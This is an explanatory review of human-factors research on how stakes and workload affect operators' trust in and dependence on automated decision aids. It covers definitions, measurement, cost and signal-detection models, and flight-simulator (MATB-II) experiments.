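# How Performance Consequences and Workload Affect Trust in Automated Decision Aids

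## Trust, dependence, stakes and workload: what the terms mean and how they are measured

An automated decision aid gives a person information, a warning or a recommendation for a decision the person still makes. Examples include blind-spot warnings in cars and traffic displays in cockpits. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades investigating when people trust such aids and when they follow them. A smaller part of this research concerns operators who face consequences for their mistakes or who are busy. Both conditions are normal on the job but easy to leave out of a laboratory study.

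In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits at a simple flight simulator and uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square in the middle of the screen. Off to one side, four gauges show the temperature and pressure of two engines, and a red warning light comes on when the automation registers a fault. The light comes on twenty times in a twenty-minute session, fourteen times (70%) for a real fault and six times as a false alarm. Each time, the volunteer can act on the light at once or check the gauges first, which means looking away from the circle.

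In this scene, the light is the aid. Task load is how strongly the circle drifts, which the experimenter sets, and workload is how busy the volunteer feels. If the experimenter adds that anyone who does badly must repeat the session, the volunteer's performance has a consequence, and the stakes are the size of the possible loss. Perceived risk is how risky the volunteer says the situation is. Trust is the volunteer's opinion of the light, and dependence is what the volunteer does when it comes on or stays dark. Overreliance is following the aid when it is wrong, such as treating one of the six false alarms as a real fault.

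### Information automation and decision automation

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens classified automation by which of four stages of human thinking it supports or replaces. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA report on cockpit automation by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), illustrates the stages with examples from flying.

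| Stage | What the automation does | Cockpit example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring information | Gathers data or draws attention to it | An alert for one aircraft system | Information automation |
| 2. Analysing information | Combines and interprets data | A suggested diagnosis | Information automation |
| 3. Selecting a decision | Proposes or chooses an action | The command "climb, climb" | Decision automation |
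| 4. Carrying out the action | Acts, with or without the pilot's consent | An automatic manoeuvre | Decision automation |

The boundary between information automation and decision automation lies between stages 2 and 3. The red light belongs to stage 1. A display that combined the four gauges and read "probable leak, left engine" would belong to stage 2. It would still be information automation, because a diagnosis does not specify what to do. A display that read "Shut down the left engine" would be decision automation. A stage 4 system that acts without consent is not a decision aid, because the person no longer decides. Some aviation writers, such as Mosier and colleagues, draw the line less strictly and allow that information automation may also take over some decisions and actions. Here, "information automation" covers only stages 1 and 2.

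Mosier and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots in a simulator flew into icing conditions. Some had a status display, which showed where ice was building up, and others had a command display, which showed what to do about it. Correct information from either display improved the pilots' performance, but wrong information harmed it more when it came from the command display. Sarter and Schroeder suggested that pilots who take no part in working out the problem may simply react to what they see.

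### Trust as an attitude, dependence as behaviour

In 2004 Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An aid's errors create the uncertainty. Vulnerability is harder to create in a laboratory, because a volunteer who loses nothing by being wrong is hardly vulnerable. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust links an aid's errors to the operator's behaviour only when the operator faces a salient choice and depending on the aid carries some risk.

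Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitude to intention to behaviour, in which trust is the attitude. After three false alarms in a row, the volunteer believes the light is unreliable (belief), trusts it less (attitude) and resolves to check the gauges every time (intention). Then the light comes on just as the circle is sliding out of the square, and the volunteer responds without checking (behaviour), still depending on the light despite trusting it less. Lee and See list shortage of time and effort among the constraints between intention and action. For example, operators may leave automation they trust switched off because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

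A person may also follow an aid they distrust because they have nothing better, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of experiments on AI advice. This can be sensible. If the volunteer cannot see the gauges, acting on every alarm from the warning light is right 70% of the time, compared with 30% for ignoring every alarm, so even a volunteer with a low opinion of the light should act on it.

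People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations reported in earlier studies and found them quite low on average. Wiczorek and Manzey varied the reliability of an alarm and held its other properties constant. Participants responded more often when they believed the alarm was more reliable, but the experiment gave no evidence that trust mediated this effect. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that trust and dependence usually correlate positively, but that the strength of the correlation varies widely. These results are compatible. Trust and dependence could also be more closely related within one person than across people, since someone may well check more after a run of false alarms has lowered their trust. A trust score therefore cannot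 be treated as a record of behaviour.

The field's terms make it easy to confuse dependence with trust. Many authors call dependence "reliance", some call it "trust behaviour", and others call it "demonstrated trust".

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the automation does and how well, which the volunteer judges by counting how often the light is right. Process is how the automation works. A volunteer who knows that the light responds to a temperature threshold, and thinks the threshold sensible, has a reason to trust it apart from the count. Purpose is why the designer built the automation and whether the operator is using it for that. The volunteer should interpret a light differently if engineers built it to catch every possible fault, accepting some false alarms, than if they built it to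 interrupt as little as possible.

People also infer one basis of trust from another. They guess how the light works from watching it perform, and how it will perform from knowing what it is for. Lee and See argue that trust based on several of these tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can be volatile. In a laboratory session of under an hour with an unfamiliar device, participants have to rely mostly on performance, so there is reason to expect their ratings of performance to change more readily than their ratings of purpose.

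In Lee and See's account, trust is good when it matches what the automation can do, and they call this match calibration. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability and distrust falls short of it, so higher trust is not necessarily better.

### Compliance and reliance

For aids that give alarms, dependence divides into two behaviours. Compliance is acting when the aid gives an alarm, and reliance, in the narrow sense, is not acting when it is silent. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, use the example of a driver who starts to change lanes without looking over their shoulder. The driver complies by pulling back if a blind-spot warning sounds, and relies on the aid by completing the change, still without looking, if no warning sounds.

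False alarms mislead operators who comply, while misses, where a real fault produces no alarm, mislead operators who rely. Designers trade one error against the other when they set the threshold for an alarm. A figure such as "70% reliable" doesn't show which kind of error an aid makes. The light in the simulator gives six false alarms and misses nothing, so an operator could safely ignore the gauges whenever it is dark. Another light with the same 70% could catch fourteen faults out of twenty, miss six and give no false alarms. Ignoring the gauges while that light was dark would be dangerous.

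People adjust to the kind of errors a system makes. Mayer and colleagues report an experiment by Sanchez in which participants whose system produced only false alarms almost always relied on it and almost never complied, while participants whose system produced only misses did the reverse. They also describe work by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which the effects were less separate. Extra misses lowered only reliance, but extra false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance. An operator often disturbed by false alarms may come to disregard the system altogether.

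### What the instruments record and what they miss

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiology. *Trust in automated vehicles* gives the main criterion for any of them as construct validity, which is roughly whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure.

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Eric Chancey and colleagues adapted one to fit Lee and See's account. Participants rate 13 statements from 1 ("not descriptive") to 12 ("very descriptive"), and performance, process and purpose are scored separately. Jian and colleagues derived an older scale from data rather than from that theory, and its two factors are trust and distrust. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared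 the two scales and found that they measure different things. Two experiments can therefore both report an effect on "trust" when they measured different attitudes. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that many questionnaires also mix statements about the attitude with statements about what the person intends to do, which brings back the confusion that the definition of trust was meant to remove.

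The timing of self-reports is also a problem. Participants who answer at the end have to rely on memory, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists recall bias among the weaknesses of self-report. Answering during the task interrupts the workload being studied. A single item such as "I trust the agent", an example from *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, takes only a few seconds and can be repeated. But researchers cannot tell from one item which basis of trust has changed, and they have no other answers to check it against for consistency.

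Behaviour is easier to count. The acceptance rate is the share of the aid's outputs that the person goes along with. The checking rate is how often, or how thoroughly, the person looks at the underlying data first. For example, someone who opens two of four relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis has checked half of them. Neither rate shows why the person acted as they did. An operator with a high opinion of a warning light and one with a low opinion of it can both accept the same alarm, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* adds that there is no behaviour to count if the person never interacts with the aid.

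A person who agrees with a correct aid may have followed it or may have reached the same answer unaided, so Raees and Papangelis criticise simple agreement rates. One remedy is to collect the person's own answer before showing the advice, then measure how far that answer changes. The experimenter must also analyse responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Otherwise, an operator who accepts everything from a very accurate aid gets an excellent score without distinguishing good advice from bad.

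Eye trackers record gaze, usually as the share of time the eyes rest on one part of the display and the number of jumps from one part to another. Gaze can reveal checks that involve no key press, but it cannot show whether the person took in what they looked at. A glance at the engine gauges may also be either a check on the light or just part of monitoring the engines.

The standard instrument for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, commonly on 21-point scales, so the six ratings total between 6 and 126. Because people normally fill it in after a block of work, a short crisis in an otherwise calm block can fail to show up in the ratings. The performance item is a problem in research on stakes, since a threat may make people judge their own performance more harshly without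 making them busier. Researchers still need the index alongside the experimenter's settings, because the settings don't measure how busy people feel. For example, making the circle drift twice as often doubles one element of task load, but volunteers may let it wander and feel no busier than before.

Perceived-risk scales work similarly. One short scale has five statements, rated in the same 12-point format as Chancey's trust scale. Experimenters use it to check whether a threat made participants see the situation as riskier. If it didn't, finding no difference in trust between the threatened and unthreatened groups is not evidence about the effect of stakes. A high score doesn't prove that participants cared much about the outcome, since those who have just heard a warning may report that the situation is risky only because the warning obviously implied it.

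### Risk, and three ways to put something at stake

Risk is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. If a volunteer has a one-in-four chance of failing, and failure means 40 extra minutes in the laboratory, the expected loss is 10 minutes. An experimenter can raise the expected loss to 20 minutes by doubling the penalty to 80 minutes, or by keeping it at 40 and making the task hard enough that the volunteer fails half the time. Stakes are the severity of the outcome. Task load affects the probability of failure, so making the task harder while a penalty is in force also raises the risk.

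Experimenters cannot ethically expose volunteers to serious harm, so they use substitutes. One is to tell participants that poor performance will mean a longer session or a repeat, with no extra compensation. Losing time is unpleasant, easy to threaten and the same kind of loss for everyone. In some experiments, the experimenter never intends to carry out the threat and explains this afterwards, so the threat works only if participants believe it.

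Experimenters can impose real, exact monetary costs by paying for results, deducting for errors or withholding a bonus. These sums are small compared with what a pilot or nuclear operator stands to lose, and a payment scheme can change behaviour without changing trust. Suppose a missed fault costs ten cents and a needless response costs one. Even if only one alarm in ten is real, ignoring an alarm costs one cent on average and responding costs 0.9 cents, so responding is the better choice. Compliance should therefore rise under such a scheme whatever participants think of the aid.

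Experimenters can also ask participants to imagine danger, or simulate it. A cover story may put a military convoy on a road where an attack is likely. Virtual reality can place the participant on a ramp high above the ground and simulate a fall after a mistake. This danger resembles what real operators face more closely than a wasted half hour does. It is also the least real of the three, because participants lose nothing, and a written story affects only people who can imagine themselves in it. Virtual height is more vivid, but fear may take up attention and so add to the workload.

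In a between-participant design, each person experiences only one condition, so existing differences between the groups add noise to the comparison. In a within-participant design, each person experiences every condition, which removes that noise but lets practice, fatigue and memory carry over from one condition to the next. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016) combined the two designs with 88 participants. Each person used both a 90% reliable system and a 60% reliable one, but was assigned to either the high-risk or the low-risk group and to systems prone to either false alarms or misses. The threat of a longer session suits separate groups because participants who had heard it would remember it in later conditions.

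## What theory predicts when stakes or workload rise

Putting a volunteer's time or money at risk, or giving them a heavier workload, could change how much they trust an aid, how often they follow it, or how closely their behaviour matches their trust. Theories of trust mostly concern the match between trust and behaviour. Theories of decision making concern behaviour, and some imply that people follow an aid less when the stakes are higher, while others imply that people follow it more.

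### Trust and having something to lose

The argument that trust requires risk comes from research on people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, and argued that people need it only in risky situations. In their model, a manager who trusts an employee takes no risk until acting on that trust, for example by giving the employee an important account. The manager will do so if trust exceeds perceived risk, which covers the possible gains and losses in the situation, apart from the manager's opinion of the employee. Higher stakes can therefore raise perceived risk without changing trust, and fewer people will then act on their trust.

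For an automated aid, this means people would depend on it less. Comparing trust with perceived risk is hard to test literally because a score of 8 for trust and a score of 8 for perceived risk measure different things, even if both scales have 12 points.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's theory concerns trust between people, and one of their examples makes it hard to apply to information automation. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Forecasters don't change this, since they only supply data, and the farmer's opinion of their accuracy affects how risky planting seems. By the same reasoning, a warning light would change how much risk an operator perceives, and trust would play little part. Lee and See avoid the problem by treating automation as an agent that people can trust. They accept that it has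 no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies its designers' intentions.

Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) reviewed the main theories and concluded that people need to trust automation only when risk exists or they perceive it. They distinguish situational risk, roughly the danger in the circumstances, from relational risk, roughly the danger in depending on a particular partner. The threat of a longer session should raise situational risk, while a run of false alarms should raise relational risk. In the limited research they found, perceived situational risk affected behaviour, and perceived relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust. The latter finding is unsurprising, since thinking it dangerous to depend on an aid is close to distrusting it.

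If the argument is right, trust should predict dependence when the operator can lose something, and predict it weakly or not at all otherwise. Chancey and Handley propose one version of this, in which trust links an aid's errors to behaviour only under risk. To test the prediction, an experimenter must compare how closely trust scores track behaviour in a group with something to lose and in a group without. Comparing the two groups' average trust tests a different claim, because the argument does not imply that a threat raises or lowers trust.

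Broader models include risk and workload among many other influences. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) concluded that trust, mental workload and risk can all affect whether people use automation, but that interactions between factors and large individual differences make use hard to predict. Their model has 14 interrelated factors, and *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* describes some as based on data and others as hypothetical. Riley had earlier suggested that the decision to use automation depends on self-confidence as well as trust.

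Hoff and Bashir divide trust into a person's general tendency to trust automation, trust learned from experience with a system, and situational trust. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarises their model as saying that situational trust depends on the external environment and the person's changing state, so both stakes and workload could affect it. Models like this help an experimenter decide what to measure, but they are hard to refute because they include so many interacting factors that almost any result would fit.

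### The cost of checking

A simple cost model makes sharper predictions. Suppose a display diagnoses engine faults, and the operator can either accept a diagnosis or check the gauges first. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the aid's accuracy, L is the loss from accepting an error and c is the cost of checking. The model assumes that a check always finds the error.

If the display is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and the operator loses 10 minutes by accepting a wrong diagnosis, accepting without checking loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute on average. A check that takes half a minute is therefore worthwhile. If the operator is so busy that looking away from the main task is equivalent to losing 2 minutes, accepting without checking is better. If the loss from a wrong diagnosis then rises to 30 minutes, the expected loss from accepting is 3 minutes and the operator should go back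 to checking.

| | Checking costs 0.5 | Checking costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An error costs 10 | Check | Accept |
| An error costs 30 | Check | Check |

Workload changes the decision only in the top row, so the model predicts that workload will affect checking less when the stakes are high. This prediction holds only while the operator has attention to spare. If looking away would mean losing control of the aircraft, checking is not worth the risk at any ordinary stakes.

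Trust enters the model through p, because operators act on the accuracy they believe the aid has. Suppose a check takes half a minute, and one operator believes the display is 90% accurate while another believes it is 97% accurate. If an error loses 10 minutes, the first operator expects to lose 1 minute by accepting the display without checking and the second expects to lose 0.3 minutes, so only the first checks. If an error loses no time, neither checks. The cost model therefore agrees with the vulnerability argument that trust makes no difference when there is nothing to lose. It also predicts that trust makes no difference when an error loses enough time, such as 100 minutes, because both operators should then check.

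Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, defend this general approach against the view that overreliance is an unavoidable bias. They argue that people choose strategically between accepting an answer and making the effort to engage with the task. In one experiment, 340 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not change overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. A harder task therefore does not necessarily make people accept more errors if checking the AI's answer still takes little effort.

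In the model, overreliance can also take less time than checking. In the top right cell of the table, the operator accepts every diagnosis, including the one in ten that is wrong. That counts as overreliance, but it loses an average of 1 minute per diagnosis, while checking takes 2. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues that nobody can judge whether people overrely on a system without first defining how much checking would be optimal.

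Real checks can miss errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it slips through. Checking pays only if the aid's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time in minutes is

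5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an aid that is wrong 10% of the time, this gives 12.3 minutes. Doubling the loss to 1,200 minutes halves the break-even error rate and lengthens the best check to 15.8 minutes. Even a perfect calculator, then, would respond to doubled stakes with only 28% more checking, which is one reason to expect modest effects from the penalties that experimenters can impose.

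Workload could enter Lijo's formula in two ways, with opposite effects on how long an operator should check. If a busy operator values each minute twice as much, the best check shortens to about 9 minutes. If being busy instead slows the search, so that finding an error takes 10 minutes on average, the best check lengthens to nearly 18 minutes and still misses twice as many errors. Time spent on the gauges is therefore a poor measure of how well an operator checks. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, which mostly switched between checking nothing and checking everything, so it is unclear how well a formula in which checking time changes gradually describes people.

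Higher stakes could also change trust itself by changing what people learn about the aid. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models users who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, while unverified use gives them a noisier impression that is biased towards optimism. If higher stakes lead people to check more, their trust should move closer to the aid's real accuracy, rising for some aids and falling for others. An experiment that averaged across good and bad aids might then find no change in trust.

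### Size and asymmetry of stakes

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions made on ambiguous evidence. An operator looks at the gauges and judges how many times likelier these readings would be with a fault than without one. If that ratio exceeds a threshold, β, the operator responds. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the formula for the best threshold:

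β = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V₁ − V₂) / (V₃ − V₄)]

P is the probability of a fault. The four values are what each outcome is worth to the operator: correctly doing nothing (V₁), responding needlessly (V₂), responding to a real fault (V₃) and missing one (V₄).

Suppose a fault occurs on one occasion in ten, a miss costs ten cents, a needless response costs one cent, and correct decisions earn nothing. The threshold is 9 × (1/10) = 0.9. If the experimenter multiplies every payoff by 100, a miss costs ten dollars and a needless response one dollar, but the ratio of the two costs is still 1/10, so the threshold stays at 0.9. If the experimenter instead doubles only the cost of a miss, to 20 cents, the threshold falls to 0.45 and the operator should respond on weaker evidence.

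The aid changes the threshold by changing P. When an alarm that is right 70% of the time goes off, P rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and, with the original payoffs, the threshold drops to about 0.04. The operator should then respond unless the readings are at least 23 times as likely without a fault as with one. When a reliable aid stays silent, P falls and the operator should require stronger evidence than before to respond.

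Changing the size of the stakes is different from changing their asymmetry. An experimenter can raise the stakes by threatening everyone with a longer session for a poor overall score, or make them asymmetric by fining misses more heavily than needless responses. Asymmetric fines should make operators respond more often both when the light is on and when it is off, which raises compliance and lowers reliance. A single combined measure of dependence could hide both changes. The threat of a longer session can also be asymmetric by accident, if participants assume that misses count for more in the overall score.

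The formula is consistent with the cost model, in which tripling the loss changed the decision only because the cost of checking stayed at 2. If that cost had also tripled, to 6, the operator would have kept accepting. A larger penalty is a reason to gather more evidence if the cost of gathering it has not risen, but not a reason to interpret the same evidence differently.

This matters for experiments in which participants have a second task. In the flight simulator, a penalty for poor performance over the whole session also raises the stakes of letting the circle drift while looking at the gauges. Both sides of the inequality grow, so participants may check as often as before.

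The values in the signal detection formula are also subjective. If losing ten dollars would feel more than a hundred times as bad to someone as losing ten cents, scaling up the money will not scale all the values by the same factor, and the threshold will move.

### When higher stakes increase dependence

An operator who cannot check the aid's advice has to choose between the aid and their own judgement. Suppose the operator is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%. If each error loses 10 points, the operator loses an average of 1 point by following the aid and 2 by ignoring it. If each error loses 30 points, the average losses are 3 and 6 points, so the aid's advantage grows from 1 point to 3. Someone who would give up 2 points for the satisfaction of deciding for themselves should therefore ignore the aid when the stakes are low and follow it when they are high.

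People seem to value deciding for themselves. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe experiments in which students viewed 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present before seeing an automated detector's verdict. Afterwards, the students chose whether the detector's answers or their own would count on ten random slides, with a reward of 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. Some explained that it seemed fairer to earn the reward themselves, and the researchers suspect that the choice also gave students a sense of control. The students could earn at most five dollars, and the amount at stake did not vary, so the experiments don't show whether more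 money would have changed their minds.

Dzindolet and colleagues' framework supports opposite predictions about higher stakes. In the framework, rewards and penalties make success more important, so people put in more effort and use the aid less. They therefore suggest that soldiers in combat may be more likely to neglect useful aids than to overuse them. But they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have made the students neglect the detector less. Both predictions can hold only if the extra effort takes different forms. Soldiers might put it into doing the task by hand, while students might put it into working out whether they or the detector were more accurate.

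This choice depends on how accurate people think they and the aid are, and they can be wrong about both. In another of the soldier experiments, participants knew that their aid was imperfect but still expected an automated aid to make only about 14 errors in 200 slides, compared with 46 for a human aid. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to overestimate their own ability as well. Douer and Meyer found that participants who were poor at a classification task depended less than they should have on an aid that was much better at it. For such people, depending more on the aid when stakes are higher would be an improvement.

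Overreliance may come from a desire to avoid responsibility for a decision or its outcome, as well as from too much trust (*Show me the evidence*, 2026). An operator who expects blame may follow the aid so that they can attribute any mistake to it, and this motive should grow with the stakes even if trust stays the same.

Delegating to a machine may not protect operators much from blame. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person. Participants who thought others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to hand over to the person, but this belief made no difference to whether they handed over to the automatic controller. One explanation is that operators feel they share responsibility with a human partner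 but remain responsible themselves when they use a machine.

### Two accounts of workload

According to the effort-saving account, busy people rely on the aid because checking it has become harder. In Dzindolet and colleagues' framework, each additional task makes it harder to put effort into the others, as do fatigue and boredom, so operators leave more to the automation even if their trust in it has not changed.

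Accuracy is another reason for busy people to depend on an aid. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, model a person and an automated system that divide a batch of targets between them. They assume that the person's performance gets worse as tasks accumulate while the automation's does not, so the person classifies better under a light load and the automation does under a heavy one. Even an operator who did not mind effort should therefore depend on the aid more when busy.

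Engaging an aid also takes effort, and Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to stay in whichever mode they started in when switching takes a lot of effort. Heavy workload could then lead people to overuse the automation in an experiment that starts with it on, and to underuse it in one that starts with manual control.

The reduced-monitoring account instead predicts that workload lowers trust, because a busy operator watches the aid less, sees less of what it gets right and misjudges its reliability. A 2018 flight-simulation experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues also suggested that task load lowers trust, but they proposed that lower trust then reduces attention to the gauges, rather than the other way around. In Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), trust in an automated source also fell as workload rose.

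This account is weak in explaining which way operators misjudge the aid. The model of unverified use implies that an operator who acts on every alarm without checking never discovers which ones were false, and so may overrate the light. For trust to fall, the aid's failures must be more noticeable than its successes, perhaps because each false alarm interrupts something urgent.

Eye-tracking data alone cannot easily separate the two accounts, because both imply that busy operators look at the gauges less. An operator who is saving effort relies on the light instead of the gauges, while one who has stopped monitoring neglects both. Responses to alarms are more informative, since acting quickly without checking suggests effort saving, while a slow or missing response suggests neglect. Comparing trust ratings under light and heavy load also helps, because only the reduced-monitoring account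 implies that trust must fall as load rises.

### The predictions side by side

In this table, dependence means accepting the aid's output without checking it, except where compliance and reliance differ.

| Account | What increases | Trust | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability argument | Stakes, from nothing to something | No predicted direction | No predicted direction, but trust predicts it better |
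| Trust compared with perceived risk | Stakes | Unchanged | Falls |
| Cost of checking | Stakes, while checking costs the same | Unchanged at first, then closer to the aid's real accuracy | Falls |
| Signal detection | All payoffs by the same factor | No prediction | Unchanged for the same evidence |
| Signal detection | Cost of a miss only | No prediction | Compliance rises, reliance falls |
| Aid more accurate than the person | Stakes | Unchanged | Rises |
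| Avoiding responsibility | Stakes | Unchanged | Rises |
| Effort saving | Workload | Unchanged at first, may later drift upwards | Rises, unless using the aid takes effort |
| Reduced monitoring | Workload | Falls | Compliance falls, but so may checking |

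## Flight-simulation experiments in which poor performance costs time

Researchers at Old Dominion University and their partners have tested several of these predictions by warning volunteers that they would have to stay longer in the laboratory if they performed poorly. Other experiments by the group made the work harder without this warning, and one combined the warning with harder work. Most of the experiments used the simulator from the opening example, with the drifting circle and four gauges, which makes their results easier to compare.

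### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The simulator is a NASA program for studying how people handle several tasks at once. The current version, the *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)*, has tracking, system monitoring, communications and resource management tasks, and a display of upcoming work. The experimenter chooses which tasks to include and which to automate. The program does not imitate a particular aircraft, so the students who usually serve as participants can learn it in a few minutes.

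In the tracking task, a force pushes the circle off centre, and the experimenter sets how quickly that force varies. In the experiments below that report this setting, light load means 0.06 cycles per second (one cycle about every 17 seconds) and heavy load means 0.12 (one about every 8 seconds).

The program scores tracking by the root mean square distance between the circle and the centre. Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues (2011) give this distance in pixels in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance*. The program squares each distance, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large drifts count for more than small ones. If the circle spends half the time 10 pixels from the centre and half the time 50 pixels from it, the average distance is 30 pixels but the score is about 36.

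In the system monitoring task, a pointer on each of the four gauges moves up and down around the middle. A green box above the gauges is normally lit. When the automation registers a fault, the green box goes dark and a red one lights up. If a pointer really has strayed, the participant must press the red box, then the green box, and then select the faulty gauge. If the warning is a false alarm, the participant should reset the warning system without selecting a gauge. By default, the program records a missed response after 15 seconds for a light and 10 seconds for a gauge.

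The red box does not identify the faulty gauge, so participants can respond correctly to a real fault only by looking at the gauges or guessing. They therefore have little opportunity to show compliance, meaning accepting a warning without checking it. The closest behavior to overreliance in this task is "correcting" a gauge during a false alarm. As a result, experiments that use this task are more informative about trust, gaze, speed and errors than about dependence.

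The warning system is information automation as defined here, because the red box indicates only that something may be wrong and the operator must find out what. Sato (2020), in the master's thesis *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, argues that the system supports the selection of a decision as well as the acquisition and analysis of information, because it recommends something for the operator to do. The experimenter's instructions do attach a response to the red box, but the box itself does not recommend one.

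### Trust as a link between errors and behaviour

The vulnerability argument implies that trust should predict behaviour better when people have something to lose. Chancey and Handley tested this with 88 participants, who flew a simulated aircraft as their main task and dealt with a warning system as a secondary one. Half of them were threatened with a longer session if they performed poorly.

More false alarms lowered compliance but not reliance, and more misses lowered reliance but not compliance. This is a clearer separation than Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found. Earlier researchers had explained such separations by supposing that people have two kinds of trust, one in an aid's alarms and one in its silences. If so, trust should explain the effect of misses on reliance, as it explains the effect of false alarms on compliance.

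Chancey and Handley used mediation analysis to check whether false alarms reduced compliance by lowering trust. Suppose a higher false-alarm rate lowers trust by 10 points and, among people who experienced the same false-alarm rate, each one-point drop in trust is associated with a drop of half a percentage point in compliance. Lower trust then accounts for a 10 × 0.5 = 5 percentage point fall in compliance. If compliance fell by 20 percentage points in total, the other 15 came about in some other way.

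Across the whole sample, trust accounted for part of the effect of false alarms on compliance. The evidence favoured no such role for trust in the effect of misses on reliance, even though participants gave the less reliable systems lower trust ratings. Participants whose aid missed faults evidently stopped relying on the absence of an alarm for reasons that the trust questionnaire did not capture. They may have learned that they still needed to check the gauges when the warning light was off.

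Chancey and Handley then analyzed the three bases of trust and the two risk groups separately. Purpose-based trust linked false alarms to compliance, and process-based trust linked them to reliance, but only among participants who faced the threat. This result fits the vulnerability argument.

Surprisingly, purpose mattered for compliance and performance did not, even though participants in a short session learn mostly about performance. Chancey offers a partial explanation in his dissertation on the same design, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*. False alarms seemed to lower performance-based trust first, which then affected the other bases and, through them, behaviour. The statistics cannot establish that order, however, because all the ratings come from one questionnaire and the analyst has to decide in advance which basis comes first.

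The result for reliance is the least secure, because false alarms had no overall effect on reliance for trust to explain. An indirect effect through trust can still exist if something else cancels it out, but this one could also be a chance finding, since the analysis covered several combinations of trust, behaviour and risk. Finding a link in one group but not the other also does not show that the groups differ. If the four combinations of threat and error type were equal in size, each contained only 22 people, so a real link could easily go undetected in one of them.

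The experimenters also could not control participants' trust the way they controlled false alarms. A naturally cautious participant might give the aid low ratings and also hesitate to act on it, without the low ratings causing the hesitation.

### Harder tracking with nothing to lose

Two experiments in Karpinsky and colleagues' *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (2018) varied participants' workload rather than the consequences of poor performance. Participants tracked the circle under light and heavy load while an aid that was right 70% of the time helped them monitor the gauges. When tracking was harder, they looked at the gauges less and rated the aid's performance and process lower, but not its purpose, even though the aid was just as reliable.

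The evidence on why load affected gaze was less consistent. In the first experiment, trust mediated the effect, which suggests that lower trust reduced attention to the gauges, but the second experiment did not reproduce this mediation. Reduced attention to the gauges could equally have lowered trust, as in the reduced-monitoring account.

Karpinsky and colleagues found no difference in trust or performance between aids that gave false alarms and aids that missed faults. Later experimenters cited this as a reason to use only false alarms. This choice simplifies the design but rules out studying reliance in the narrow sense, because an aid that never misses a fault is always right when it is silent.

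### Crossing the threat with task load

Participants in Karpinsky and colleagues' study lost nothing by overlooking a fault, so they may have neglected the gauges on purpose when the circle became harder to control. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, repeated the design but added a threat. They expected heavy load to lower trust again, but less so among participants who faced the threat.

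Forty people from the university community took part for course credit. Each completed one 20-minute block under light load and one under heavy load, in an order that varied between participants. Sato and colleagues told the high-risk group beforehand that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment, which would have taken at least another 40 minutes. They never enforced this and explained the deception at the end. They give no criterion for poor performance, so participants may have had different ideas of how close they were to failing. All participants knew the aid was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

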